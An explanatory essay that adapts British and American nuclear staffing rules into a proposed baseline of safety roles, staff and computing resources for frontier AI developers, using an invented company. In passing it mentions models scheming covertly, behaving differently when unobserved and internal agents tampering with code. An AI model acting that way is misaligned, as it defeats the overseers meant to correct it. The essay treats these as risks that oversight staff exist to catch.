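# A minimum baseline of safety roles and resources at a frontier AI developer

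## What a nuclear baseline is and why AI developers might need one

British nuclear operators must keep a nuclear baseline, a record of the posts, staffing and skills on which safety depends, and must check proposed reorganisations against it. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, also employ people to prevent serious harm. Some test new models for dangerous abilities, some study how to make models behave as intended, and others protect the company's systems or respond to incidents. A safety baseline would be the equivalent record for such a company.

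Suppose a frontier developer loses a third of the people who evaluate its models, through layoffs, resignations or transfers to a product team. A useful way to measure the loss would be to compare the remaining team with a statement, written before the loss, of what the team has to do and how many people with which skills that takes. Last year's headcount is a poor measure because last year's team may already have been too small, or larger than the work required. The size of a rival's team is a poor measure for the same reason.

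Larkfield is an invented company, and all figures for it are made up. It has 2,500 staff, 100,000 AI chips and four frontier model releases a year. If four releases keep its evaluators fully busy, and the work grows in proportion to the number of releases, two thirds of the team can cover between two and three. With a team that size, Larkfield's managers can release fewer models, hire, borrow people from elsewhere, or test each model less thoroughly. Without a record of what four releases require, testing can become less thorough without anyone deciding that it should.

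### Licence Condition 36

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses nuclear sites in Great Britain and attaches a standard set of conditions to each licence. Condition 36, given in full in ONR's guide for inspectors, *LC 36* (current issue April 2026), requires the licensee to provide and maintain "adequate financial and human resources" for safe operation. The licensee must also control any change to its structure or resources that may affect safety. This includes classifying changes by safety significance and documenting why a proposed change is safe. ONR can direct the licensee to halt a change, and the licensee may not resume it without ONR's consent.

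The duty to have adequate resources applies even when a licensee cuts no staff, so a licensee can fall short if its workload grows and its staff does not. ONR also applies the condition to the whole company, so a change at headquarters or on the board counts if it could affect nuclear safety.

### The record behind the word "adequate"

Condition 36 does not set a number for adequate staffing. The licensee must show that its staffing is adequate, and it does this largely through its nuclear baseline. *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* (2025), ONR's guidance for inspectors, describes the baseline as a licensee's means of demonstrating that its structure, staffing and skills are enough to manage nuclear safety and will remain so.

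ONR gives the baseline two purposes. The main one is to demonstrate that the licensee has adequate staffing for every activity that could affect nuclear safety, whether immediately or years later. The other is to describe intended staffing levels, so that the licensee can judge proposed changes against them. If a company only recorded its present staffing and measured later cuts against that, the comparison would not reveal an existing shortage. ONR therefore requires evidence that the present staffing is adequate, not just a record of it.

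The guidance distinguishes a post, which is a position on the organisation chart, from a role, which is a specific activity or responsibility. One post may hold several roles. At Larkfield, a senior evaluator's post might include designing the tests for biological-weapons knowledge, training new evaluators and taking turns on the incident rota. If Larkfield abolishes the post, all three responsibilities need new owners. ONR expects that nobody will hold both an operational role and an oversight role for the same activity, so whoever independently reviews the biological tests could not take over designing them.

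ONR also expects the people in each role to have the time and skill to do the work to the required standard, after allowing for leave, training and sickness, so naming someone for each one is not enough.

### A safety case for the organisation

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. Nuclear licensees make such cases for their plants. The main industry guide to baselines, the Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum's *Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change* (2025), describes the baseline as a significant part of the "safety case for the organisation". ONR uses a similar phrase, "the people safety case".

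The Forum argues that licensees should treat organisational changes as carefully as changes to equipment. A licensee would not modify safety-related plant without first assessing the risk, and the plant's safety also depends on the numbers, skills and responsibilities of the people who design, operate and maintain it. The Forum therefore recommends that licensees presume any organisational change could affect nuclear safety unless someone can justify the opposite view. If a manager wants to merge two teams, the burden is on the manager to show that the merger is safe.

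The guide supports this with accidents, several of them outside the nuclear industry:

- Columbia: the board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle in 2003 concluded that the safety organisation lacked resources and capability and "was not an effective voice" on technical issues.
- Texas City: the Baker report, which followed the 2005 explosion at BP's refinery there, found that BP had not always identified the resources needed for strong process safety at its five US refineries.
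- Longford: Esso moved key expertise away from its Australian gas plant without adequate thought for the consequences, and a fatal fire and explosion followed in 1998.

These are one-line summaries of long inquiries, and the Forum chose them to make a point. They are good evidence that companies have let safety capability decline before a disaster, but much weaker evidence that a written baseline would have prevented one.

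### How a licensee builds a baseline

The Forum divides the work into four phases: establish the arrangements, define, assess and manage.

Establishing the arrangements means deciding who is responsible for the record. The board is accountable for adequate staffing for nuclear safety, a senior executive is accountable for the baseline, and trained staff maintain it. Line managers are accountable for the accuracy of the entries about their teams.

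In the define phase, the licensee first lists its activities that affect nuclear safety. It then decides which of the necessary knowledge and people must stay inside the organisation for it to remain in control of safety (its core safety capability), and what it can buy in. Only then does it draw the organisation chart, identify the posts and roles, and set the numbers and skills for each, because a company that started with its current chart would tend to reproduce its current staffing. The result should describe a fully capable organisation, not the minimum crew that could shut a plant down. An established operator can support its numbers with records of overtime, maintenance backlogs and past performance at a known staffing level, while a new one has to use data from similar sites or analyse the tasks from first principles.

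The licensee then compares its staff with the people it needs and looks for weaknesses that a headcount would miss. The Forum's worked example has eight kinds of post. All of them are filled, and the policy team has four people where the baseline requires one. Even so, three of the eight need immediate action. The safety manager and the two senior engineers are close to retirement and have no successors in line. An engineer is a singleton, meaning the only person with a technical skill the organisation needs, and nobody is ready to step in. A manager looking for savings would see a surplus of three people in the table, but that surplus would not help if the engineer resigned.

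An organisation manages its baseline by keeping it current and using it for succession planning and recruitment as well as for judging reorganisations. The Forum recommends reviewing the baseline at least once a year, and adds that a weakness that persists from one review to the next may mean the baseline itself is wrong.

It is debatable whether a baseline is worth the effort. ONR says it should not add much work, since any organisation needs to know which people and skills it depends on. The Forum is more cautious. It warns that adding compliance arrangements after the fact encourages a culture concerned with appearances, and that a baseline covering everybody, down to the caterers who feed the safety staff, would draw attention away from the posts that matter most. A frontier developer that compiled a baseline only because an auditor asked for one would risk both problems.

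### Safety cases and safety frameworks in AI

AI developers already have documents to which they could attach a baseline. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the nuclear and aviation practice of preparing safety cases to AI models. It envisages a developer preparing the case before a major decision, such as whether to deploy a model, and an independent third party reviewing it.

Frontier safety frameworks are more common so far. A framework is a developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers have voluntarily published such frameworks since 2023. Most focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, advanced cyber capabilities and autonomous behaviour. A framework commits the developer to running certain tests before certain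 decisions, and to applying certain safeguards if the results are bad. A baseline addresses the separate question of whether the developer employs enough people to meet those commitments.

*Silent Revision* (2026) tracks changes to these frameworks, including some that developers did not announce. In one case, a developer replaced the statement that a safety case "will be updated through red-teaming" (testing by deliberate attack) with wording that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". The original wording required the company to have people who could attack the model and revise the case. Under the new wording, the company could lose those people and still comply with its framework. The study also found that xAI replaced a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards without explaining why. A baseline that took its list of activities from the current framework would therefore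 shrink whenever the framework did. To prevent this, the baseline would need to list the activities separately and require a justification for removing any of them.

### Which safety claims depend on continuing work

Many claims about a model's safety stay true only while people keep doing certain work, though some depend almost entirely on properties of the model that are fixed once training ends.

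| Claim about a model | Work that keeps it true |
|---|---|
| It lacks a dangerous ability | Rerunning tests when the model, its tools or the known methods of prompting it change |
| Its safeguards block misuse | Reviewing flagged use and closing new ways round the safeguards |
| Oversight would catch it misbehaving | Reading alerts, investigating them and acting in time |
| The company could contain an incident | Keeping a rota of responders who have practised |

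The first and third rows are easy to confuse. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines a safety case that Google DeepMind presented as an inability case, an argument that the model could not do the harm in question. But the case assumed the model would be overseen, which on the paper's analysis made it a control case, an argument that measures around the model would keep it in check. A customer who buys the model does not get the oversight with it. The same reasoning applies inside the developer. If the staff who provide the oversight leave, one of the premises of the safety argument is no longer true, even though the model has not changed.

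The simplest solution would be a model whose aims were so reliably good that no deployment could lead to harm, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) identifies no safety case that argues this. Developers can instead reduce the risk. The paper cites work by OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research in which a training method cut scheming, where a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend, from over 10% to under 1%. Even after this large improvement, somebody has to watch for the scheming that remains and measure the rate again for the next model.

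This kind of work is easy to let slide, because on most days nothing happens when people skip it. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) borrows its title term from accident research, where it describes how an organisation comes to accept departures from its own standards. The paper cites public accounts by researchers who left frontier laboratories between 2024 and 2026, including Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and William Saunders. Several describe standards eroding over successive deployments in which nothing visibly went wrong. The paper presents its argument as conceptual, and testimony from people who resigned is a selective sample. But if the process is even partly real, a company cannot rely on its own sense of what is normal to detect cuts to safety work, so a standard fixed in advance has some value.

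### Where an AI developer differs from a reactor operator

A nuclear site changes slowly, through phases of construction, operation and decommissioning that last years, so an annual review of its baseline may be enough. At Larkfield, a baseline written in January would predate four of the developer's models by the following January. ONR expects the frequency of review to match the pace of organisational change, so the same approach could work for a frontier developer with more frequent reviews. The natural trigger for a review would probably be a new model or a jump in capability rather than a date.

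The methods are a harder problem, because the science of testing models is young and nobody has a settled list of tests. A nuclear operator that uses overtime and backlogs to justify its staffing can assume that the maintenance in the backlog is the right maintenance. An empty backlog at Larkfield would mean only that the evaluators had run all the tests they planned, and those tests might miss what matters in the model. A safety baseline could therefore establish that a developer has the people to carry out its safety plan, but not that the plan is good.

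Condition 36 covers financial and human resources, which are most of what a cut could remove at a reactor. Safety researchers and evaluators at a frontier developer also need computing power, and they use the same AI chips that other teams want for training and for serving customers. If a product launch takes the chips that Larkfield's evaluators were about to use, the tests will not run even though every post is filled, and a record of staff alone would not show the loss.

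### The nearest AI equivalents

Two existing arrangements come close to parts of a baseline. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for four layers: controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team to check that the controls work, an external auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee all three. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives the dates that followed: each company is to form its internal safety team and hire its auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027.

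Those standards, however, cover technical controls, not staffing. The commitment to form a team specifies no size, skills or budget, so a team of two would satisfy it. The accord is also voluntary.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to Condition 36. Its signatories commit to creating, implementing and updating a safety and security framework, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. They must also give the people who manage the most serious risks the resources to do so. *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers*, a summary by ASIS, an association of security professionals, lists these resources as human, financial, informational and computational. Computing power goes beyond what British nuclear law requires. The code's requirement resembles the opening duty of Condition 36, but the summary does not mention the written record that makes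 that duty specific, in which a company would set out how many people and chips each safety function needs, why that is enough, and what it will check before taking any away.

No developer or regulator seems to have published a full AI counterpart to the nuclear baseline. Some developers may well have the pieces internally, in hiring plans, on-call rotas and computing budgets. ONR allows for this among its licensees, whose arrangements are often part of wider business systems, and suggests an overarching document that refers to them all.

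## What "minimum" means, and whether it should be a number

A developer that set out to write a safety baseline would soon have to decide what level of staffing to describe. "Minimum" could mean any of three levels:

- **Safe-state crew:** the people needed to bring the operation to a safe condition and hold it there.
- **Working organisation:** the people needed to do all the planned work properly and to cope with foreseeable emergencies.
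- **Legal floor:** the level below which the law requires an activity to stop, whatever the company thinks of its own staffing.

ONR expects a nuclear baseline to describe the working organisation, not just the roles in a site's minimum staffing arrangements or those that would keep the plant in a "quiescent shutdown state". The exception is a site whose purpose is to stay shut down.

A record of only the safe-state crew would reveal very few staff losses. An operator could dismiss the people who write its safety cases, its independent reviewers and most of its maintenance staff, and still employ everyone on the list. The reactor would run normally the next day, and the damage would appear months or years later. ONR also wants the baseline to cover periods of change and possible emergencies, because an emergency can begin when everybody is busy with ordinary work.

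The same thing could happen at Larkfield. A few engineers could halt a training run and lock down the company's systems. If the baseline listed only them, Larkfield could lose all its evaluators and release its next model untested without falling below its minimum.

The phrase "minimum baseline" makes sense only if it means the smallest organisation that can do all the planned work safely. That size shrinks if the company plans fewer releases. ONR accepts reducing or delaying work as one response to a shortage.

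A nuclear licensee also doesn't have to stop work whenever it falls below its baseline. ONR expects it to know where the gaps are, to have temporary measures in place and a credible plan to fill the gaps, and to be able to justify continuing in the meantime. A company that falls below a floor can't continue on that basis. Between the baseline and the floor, a company can operate short-staffed if it can show that doing so is safe.

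### What a safe state would be at an AI developer

The safe state for a nuclear reactor is well understood. US regulations (eCFR) list the actions that may be necessary to make a reactor safe and stable after an accident, including shutting it down, cooling it for the long term, preventing the chain reaction from restarting and controlling radioactive releases. Most of these actions are ongoing, because nuclear fuel gives off heat long after the reaction stops.

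Frontier developers seem to have no agreed equivalent. Stopping training is the obvious candidate. It prevents the company from creating a more capable model, but it does nothing about existing models.

A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so somebody has to guard the weights for as long as they exist. Deleting them would remove the hazard, but it would also destroy the company's main asset and, if the model had misbehaved, the evidence that investigators would need.

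It is less clear whether a safe state would include withdrawing models from customers. Withdrawal stops misuse through the company's own service. But some customers will rely on the model for important work, such as defending a hospital's network, and would suddenly lose it. Others might switch to a rival with weaker safeguards. If the company keeps serving customers, it still has to review flagged use and respond to incidents, so it needs much of its normal safety staff. The AI agents that the company uses internally can also keep acting on its systems after the public service has closed.

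| State | Hazards that remain | Staff who must stay |
|---|---|---|
| Training stopped, models still serving customers | Misuse, misbehaving agents, theft of weights | Misuse reviewers, oversight staff, security, incident responders |
| Customer service also stopped, internal agents still running | Misbehaving agents, theft of weights | Oversight staff, security, incident responders |
| All models stopped, weights kept | Theft of weights | Security, incident responders |

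Only the last row resembles a cold reactor. The right state depends on the emergency. If Larkfield found that one of its models could help customers with a biological weapon, it would need to withdraw that model, and stopping an unrelated training run would achieve little. If it suspected its internal agents of tampering with its code, it would need to stop the agents first. A developer could decide in advance which state to aim for in each kind of emergency, and who would be needed to reach it. No such state is available for a model whose weights the developer has already published, because it cannot recall the copies.

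Restarting also requires staff. The US rules require a senior operator to be on site during start-up, recovery from an unplanned shutdown, and refuelling. While a plant is moving fuel in the reactor core, the person supervising the work must have no other duties. At Larkfield, evaluators would have to confirm that a withdrawn model's fault was gone before customers got it back. The last row of the table includes no evaluators, so a company reduced to that safe-state crew could stop safely but would have nobody to check that it was safe to restart.

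### The American control-room table

The best-known fixed staffing numbers in the nuclear industry come from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. The NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026) gives the history. Before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the rules required one operator at the controls and a senior operator on site or on call. In July 1983 the NRC published a stricter rule, 10 CFR 50.54(m), which sets the number of licensed operators on every shift. These are its requirements for three types of plant, with senior operators given first and operators second:

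| Reactors running | One reactor | Two reactors, one control room | Three reactors, three control rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 + 1 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 3 |
| One | 2 + 2 | 2 + 3 | 2 + 4 |
| Two | – | 2 + 3 | 3 + 5 |
| Three | – | – | 4 + 6 |

The table sets separate minimums for running and shut-down plants. A plant with one reactor needs four licensed people on shift while it runs and two while it is shut down. The NRC's 2005 *Guidance for Assessing Exemption Requests* finds a deliberate margin in these numbers, which provide enough people to operate the plant safely "plus one more, in case something happens to one of them". The requirement also implies a much larger workforce, because the NRC's review criteria for large reactors call for enough licensed staff to fill five shift rotations. Four people on shift therefore means at least 20 in all.

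A fixed number makes a shortfall easy to identify. The NRC's *Control Room Staffing Below Minimum Regulatory Requirements* describes an incident at the Byron nuclear station on 14 October 1993, when one reactor was at full power and the other was shut down. The senior operator in charge handed over to a colleague and went on a routine tour. The colleague then left to investigate an equipment problem, and for about 22 minutes the control room had no senior operator. The remaining operators did not realise this until somebody called to speak to the person in charge. The same notice records a lapse of about 40 seconds at another plant. Because the rule requires a senior operator in the control room, nobody had to debate whether staffing was adequate in either case.

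The table fits only sites with no more than three reactors and no more than two to a control room. It also covers only two jobs, so a plant could meet it in full and still have too few maintenance engineers. The NRC now acknowledges that the numbers, which it based on large water-cooled reactors, could be too high or too low for newer designs.

### How an operator earns an exemption

A company that wants a smaller crew than the table requires can apply for an exemption, but it has to show that the public would be about as safe. NRC staff review the application in 11 steps. They establish what role people play in running the plant and which conditions would be hardest for the proposed crew. They look at experience from similar plants, how the design divides work between people and machines, and whether each person would have time for their tasks. Then they examine the staffing plan.

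The NRC considers the next step, validation, the most important. Validation uses performance tests to find out whether the proposed crew can operate the plant safely. NRC staff relied partly on such a test when they approved a plan for NuScale, which designs small reactors. The plan had no dedicated shift technical advisor, an engineer who supports the operators. The staff also relied on a task analysis, the design's lower dependence on operator action, and the ample time available to call for help.

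AI developers could borrow the idea of validation. Suppose a Larkfield manager argues that new software lets two thirds of the evaluators do the whole team's work. Colleagues could train a dangerous behaviour into a test model, without telling the evaluators what it was, and see whether the smaller team found it in the time allowed for a normal release. One success would not prove much, since a planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one, but it would be better evidence than the manager's estimate. A failure would be strong evidence that the smaller team is not enough.

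The United States has since dropped the fixed table for plants licensed under a new set of rules, Part 53. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) dates the final version to 30 March 2026. Under the staffing provisions in the eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*, if a plant depends on operators to limit the effects of an accident, the applicant proposes the numbers, positions and qualifications for every mode of operation and supports them with analysis of how people would do the work. The NRC then approves the staffing plan as part of the licence, so there is still a definite number to check, but it is based on the case made for that particular plant.

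### The British approach

British licensees also have to justify their own staffing numbers, for the whole organisation and not just the control room. ONR lets a licensee start from either the number of people it needs or the number it has, as long as it gives reasons. It does not expect a detailed task analysis for every activity, which it considers impracticable, and relies more on performance indicators.

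This flexibility would suit an AI developer, whose work changes too quickly for a table written years earlier. It also requires more expertise from the regulator. An inspector could have established the facts at Byron by checking a staff list and the time, but one reading Larkfield's justification for its evaluation team would need to know enough about testing models to recognise a weak argument. Most people with that knowledge probably work for developers.

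An established nuclear operator can cite its past performance, but a frontier developer's record would be much weaker evidence, because the developer has made few releases and the worst outcomes should be rare. Suppose Larkfield has made 12 releases over three years with the same team, and none has led to a serious incident. If each release had the same independent probability *p* of a serious incident, the chance of 12 clean releases would be (1 − *p*)^12, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 22%. At the usual 5% threshold, the clean record is therefore compatible with a serious incident in one release out of five. Larkfield would have to justify its staffing mainly by analysing the work.

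Some safety work is still simple enough for a fixed number. If a qualified incident responder must be on duty at all times, an inspector can check the rota, and the requirement will not go out of date when the next model arrives. The amount of evaluation and alignment research needed depends on what the models can do and what the staff find, so a number that each developer has to justify is more useful there than one that applies to all developers.

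### What nurse staffing laws show

Hospitals provide the best evidence on whether legal staffing floors work. The Australian state of Queensland introduced a minimum of one nurse to four patients on day shifts. *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) compared 27 hospitals subject to the law with 28 that were not, before the change and two years after it. Queensland Health notes that the sample covered adults on general medical and surgical wards and left out maternity and psychiatric patients.

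The study included 231,902 patients in the first period and 257,253 in the second, according to HealthDay News (2021). Staffing improved under the law. Mortality fell significantly in the hospitals the law covered and did not change significantly in the others. India Medtoday's *More nurses lead to fewer patient deaths, readmissions* reports that for each one fewer patient per nurse, the chance of death and of readmission fell by 7%, and the length of stay by 3%.

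This is good evidence by the standards of staffing policy, though it does not come from a randomised trial. The law determined which hospitals had to comply, so other differences between the two groups could explain part of the result. There was only one measurement before the law and one after, so it is also hard to rule out a trend that had already begun. The 7% figure describes the effect of a lighter workload, which a hospital could achieve without a law.

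Other research supports the link between staffing and deaths. *Cost-effectiveness of eliminating hospital understaffing by nursing staff* (2025) analysed 626,313 admissions to 185 hospital units. For each of the first five days that a patient spent on a ward short of registered nurses, their risk of death at any given time rose by 8%. The study counted a ward as short when its staffing was below that ward's own average, so a ward that was always understaffed would still have counted as adequately staffed on about half its days.

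A minimum also has little effect unless it is enforced. *Association between the bed-to-nurse ratio and 30-day post-discharge mortality* reports that South Korea's legal minimum for nurses is low by international standards, and that about a third of the hospitals in the study still did not meet it.

Two lessons probably apply to AI. A legal floor can raise staffing, and somebody has to check compliance. The Queensland result itself does not transfer, because it depends on conditions that AI developers do not share. Hospitals count deaths and treat enough patients for researchers to detect a difference of a few per cent. Larkfield would make 40 releases in ten years, and if all went well it would have no disasters to count at any level of staffing. Patients on a general ward also need roughly similar amounts of care, whereas one new model may take far longer to test than the last. A rule of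 ten evaluators per model could be too strict for a minor update and much too lax for a model with a new dangerous ability.

### Would a floor become a ceiling?

One objection to legal floors is that companies will treat them as targets. Suppose a developer called Larkfield employs 12 people to test its models for biological-weapons knowledge, and a regulator then sets a floor of eight. A manager looking for savings will ask why the company pays for four more than the law requires. The regulator may have chosen eight because it was the most it could expect of every developer, which has little to do with how many testers Larkfield needs. But once the number is law, it looks like an official opinion that eight is enough.

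A safety baseline is a partial answer. If Larkfield has recorded its reasons for having 12 people, it still has to justify a cut to nine, even though nine is above the floor of eight. This works only if the regulator takes the baseline as seriously as the floor. A regulator with few inspectors could easily end up enforcing only the floor, because checking that a team has eight people takes a few minutes, while assessing the case for 12 could take weeks.

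How much this matters depends on companies' existing staffing. In Korea, if inspectors had enforced a minimum, about a third of the hospitals in the study would have had to add nurses, and that gain might have justified drift towards the minimum at the others. If every frontier developer already employs more people than a minimum would require, the rule would add no staff and its main effect could be to reduce staffing. A regulator would therefore need comparable staffing figures from the developers before choosing a number.

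The risk also varies with the kind of work. Every developer needs somebody on duty who can respond to an incident, and little is lost if a company does exactly that and no more. Alignment research, the study of how to make models behave as intended, has no natural stopping point, so any number set by law would be arbitrary, and companies that now exceed it would have a reason to cut back.

### When nobody knows how much alignment work is enough

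The other main objection, which applies to baselines as well as floors, is that nobody knows how many people alignment requires. Fifty researchers might be plenty for the next model, or 500 might fail because the problem depends on an idea nobody has had yet. A company that wrote "50" in its baseline and employed 50 people would appear to have shown something about safety when it had only matched a guess.

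Nuclear regulators have dealt with a milder version of this problem at sites under construction, where the work and the staff it requires keep changing. ONR recognises that a single fixed baseline may not suit such a project. It expects the licensee to link its staffing to its programme of work, so that it always has a valid baseline for what it is doing at the time. The licensee can do this with a series of phased baselines. Work may pause at a hold point before a new phase until the licensee has confirmed that it has the people and skills for it.

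At Larkfield, the phases could follow the life of a model. The company might set one hold point before a training run much larger than any previous one, another before staff start using the model internally, and a third before release. For each, the baseline would list the questions the alignment team had to answer and the people needed to answer them. Before internal use, the team might have to establish whether the model behaves differently when its inputs suggest that nobody is watching. Larkfield would then have to say whether this team could answer these questions about this model before the next step, rather than how much alignment research is enough in general.

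The comparison with construction is weaker than it looks. The builder of a new nuclear power station does not yet have the staff to operate it, but knows from other stations roughly what staff it will need, so phasing solves the problem of when to have them in place. Larkfield does not know what its next phase will require, and its list of questions could omit the one that matters. A new station also has no nuclear fuel on site for most of its construction, so an error in an early phase is unlikely to cause a nuclear accident, whereas Larkfield is already running powerful models while it builds the next one. And a model can gain new abilities between hold points, for example when an engineer connects it to new tools, so some hold points would have to depend on such changes rather than on the release schedule.

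Even so, if the alignment team is too small or the science is too weak to answer a question, hold points would delay the next phase instead of leaving the team to do what it can before a fixed release date. The delay would give the company a commercial reason to hire people who could answer the question. That helps when more people would produce an answer. If no team of any size could establish that the next model was safe to train, hiring would not solve the problem, and Larkfield would have to decide whether to train the model at all.

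## Which roles belong on the list

A safety baseline for the whole working organisation has to specify which roles it includes, and job titles are a poor guide. At Larkfield, the "head of AI safety" might spend most of the week on public relations, while an engineer on the billing team maintains the only tool that can cut off a dangerous customer's access.

### The nuclear test

British nuclear operators choose the roles on their baseline by considering what could happen if somebody did a job badly or not at all. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum recommends including a role if action or inaction by the person or group holding it could affect nuclear safety, directly or indirectly, immediately or later. This test covers hands-on work and supervising, managing, governing, overseeing, assuring, challenging, defining or directly supporting what others do.

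The wording includes people whom a narrower test would miss. "Inaction" covers an inspector whose absence lets a crack grow, and "later" covers a designer whose mistake is discovered after ten years.

A role belongs on the list if it can affect safety, whatever its rank. ONR expects a licensee to trace its organisation down to the level where it can see no effect on safety, and rejects stopping at supervisors. Control-room staff, maintainers and people who write safety cases may all rank below supervisors. ONR also considers the responsibilities of the role, not the attributes of the person who holds it, so an eminent physicist whose job has no bearing on safety does not belong on the list.

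A loose reading of the test would include almost everybody, which the Forum wants to avoid. It does not normally expect a baseline to include finance, procurement or general administration, unless particular people there have safety duties. Some licensees also sort roles by how directly and how soon they can affect the plant. At Larkfield, an incident responder's mistake could do harm within minutes, while an evaluator's might surface months after a release. A poor training course for new evaluators would do harm indirectly, through the tests they later ran.

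### From a safety claim to a role

The test settles whether a role belongs once somebody has thought of it. To find the roles, nuclear licensees start from their safety functions. An AI developer could start from the claims it makes about its models and take four steps:

1. Take a claim that the company relies on.
2. List the activities that keep the claim true.
3. Name the role behind each activity.
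4. State the skill that the role requires.

Suppose Larkfield claims that its deployed models give no significant help to somebody with basic scientific training who wants to make a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), that company's frontier safety framework, describes a similar danger and the protections Anthropic maintains against it. Automatic classifiers block dangerous exchanges, and trusted users can get exemptions. Anthropic also has people attack the safeguards, pays outsiders who find weaknesses, gathers intelligence on threats and maintains security controls. If Larkfield used the same protections, it would need at least these roles:

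| Activity that keeps the claim true | Role | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what counts as dangerous help | Biological threat specialist | Laboratory biology, and knowledge of which steps defeat most would-be weapon makers |
| Retesting and repairing the classifiers for each model | Safeguards engineer | Training classifiers and measuring what they miss |
| Attacking the safeguards | Red-teamer | Getting round safeguards, and enough biology to tell real help from nonsense |
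| Granting exemptions to trusted users | Access reviewer | Checking who applicants are and why they need an exemption |
| Reviewing flagged use and closing accounts | Misuse investigator | Recognising harmful intent across many conversations |
| Following new methods of attack | Threat analyst | Knowing where attackers share their methods |
| Guarding the weights | Security engineer | Defending against outside thieves and insiders |

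A quick check on the second step is to ask whether the claim would still be true if nobody did the activity for six months. Designing the first classifier was essential, but the claim would still be true if the designer moved on. It would probably not be true after six months without retesting, because Larkfield would have released two new models by then and attackers would have had time to find new methods.

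Starting from claims helps identify roles that a search for safety staff could miss, such as the access reviewer. This person grants exemptions, each of which switches off a protection for one customer, and so decides who can get the dangerous help. Larkfield might well have put that job in its sales department.

The skill in the last column should be specific enough to rule people out. If the red-teamer's entry said only "machine-learning experience", Larkfield could replace a departing red-teamer with somebody who cannot tell a working laboratory method from plausible nonsense. The problem might go unnoticed, because the role would be filled on paper and the replacement would still produce red-teaming reports.

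The method finds only the roles behind claims the company already makes. This is a weakness because developers tend to concentrate on dangers they have already listed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria, and most scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends that testers also explore a model without keeping to predefined categories. It gives the example of models that can take in very long documents, which may become dangerous through what a user gives them to read even if they learned nothing dangerous in training. Larkfield can bring this work into the derivation by adding a claim that it has searched for dangers not on its list, which would require someone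 to do the searching.

### What has to stay inside the company

Larkfield could pay other companies to do much of this work. Nuclear licensees also use contractors, but ONR expects each licensee to keep its core safety capability, meaning the knowledge and people it needs to stay in control of safety.

One part of it is the ability to be an "intelligent customer", which means knowing when work is needed, specifying and supervising it, and judging the result. If Larkfield hires a specialist firm to test a model's biological knowledge, it needs someone on staff who can tell whether the firm asked the right questions. Otherwise it could take a weak test as evidence that the model is safe. Another part is "design authority", an understanding of what a plant's designers intended and the limits within which the plant is safe. At an AI developer, this would mean knowing how the company trained a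 model and the assumptions behind its safeguards.

A regulator may look closely at who controls a company's safety policies and who employs its key staff, as the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) did for the planned nuclear power station at Sizewell C. According to ONR's *Organisational capability proportionate reassessment of an application by Sizewell C Limited* (2024), it held back a site licence in 2022, partly because a shareholder agreement gave control of key safety and security policies to a holding company instead of the company that would hold the licence. The applicant also relied on seconded staff. In March 2022 it undertook to employ its key people directly, but then postponed the move. The two managing directors transferred in January 2024, and the company aimed to transfer the rest of its core safety capability by April 2025.

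ONR's assessors recommended granting the licence before that process was complete. They accepted a credible plan at a site where reactor construction had not started. A frontier developer that belongs to a larger group would face a similar question about whether it or its parent controls safety policy.

### A draft list for a frontier developer

The table below applies the nuclear test to the main safety functions of a frontier developer. It is this reference's own synthesis, and no regulator or developer has adopted it. "Partly" in the last column means outsiders can do some of the work, as long as the developer keeps people who can specify and judge it.

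| Function | Role | What fails without it | Must it stay in-house? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Researcher who studies whether good behaviour in tests will continue elsewhere | The company cannot tell a well-behaved model from one that only tests well | Yes, though outsiders can add studies |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Evaluator for each listed danger | A model goes out with an ability nobody measured | Partly |
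| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Tester who looks for unlisted dangers | New dangers come to light only after release | Partly |
| Safeguards | Engineer who retests and repairs them | Known ways round them stay open | Yes |
| Safeguards | Access reviewer who grants exemptions | Dangerous users get unfiltered answers | Yes |
| Misuse monitoring | Investigator who reviews flagged use | Misuse that gets past the safeguards continues | Partly |
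| Oversight of internal AI agents | Reviewer who investigates alerts | A misbehaving agent carries on | Yes |
| Security | Engineer who protects weights and internal systems | A thief can run the model without safeguards | Partly |
| Incident response | Incident lead and technical responders | Nobody takes charge and the harm spreads | The lead, yes; some specialists can be on contract |
| Safety-case authorship | Author who keeps the argument up to date | Nobody notices when a change removes one of its premises | Yes, with contract authors at busy times |
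| Independent challenge | Reviewer who does not answer to the people whose decisions they check | Mistakes and wishful thinking go unchallenged | Yes, alongside outside reviewers |
| Executive ownership | Executive accountable for safety staff and resources | Nobody has to fix a shortage | Yes |

As on a nuclear baseline, one person may hold several of these roles. How many people each role needs is a separate question.

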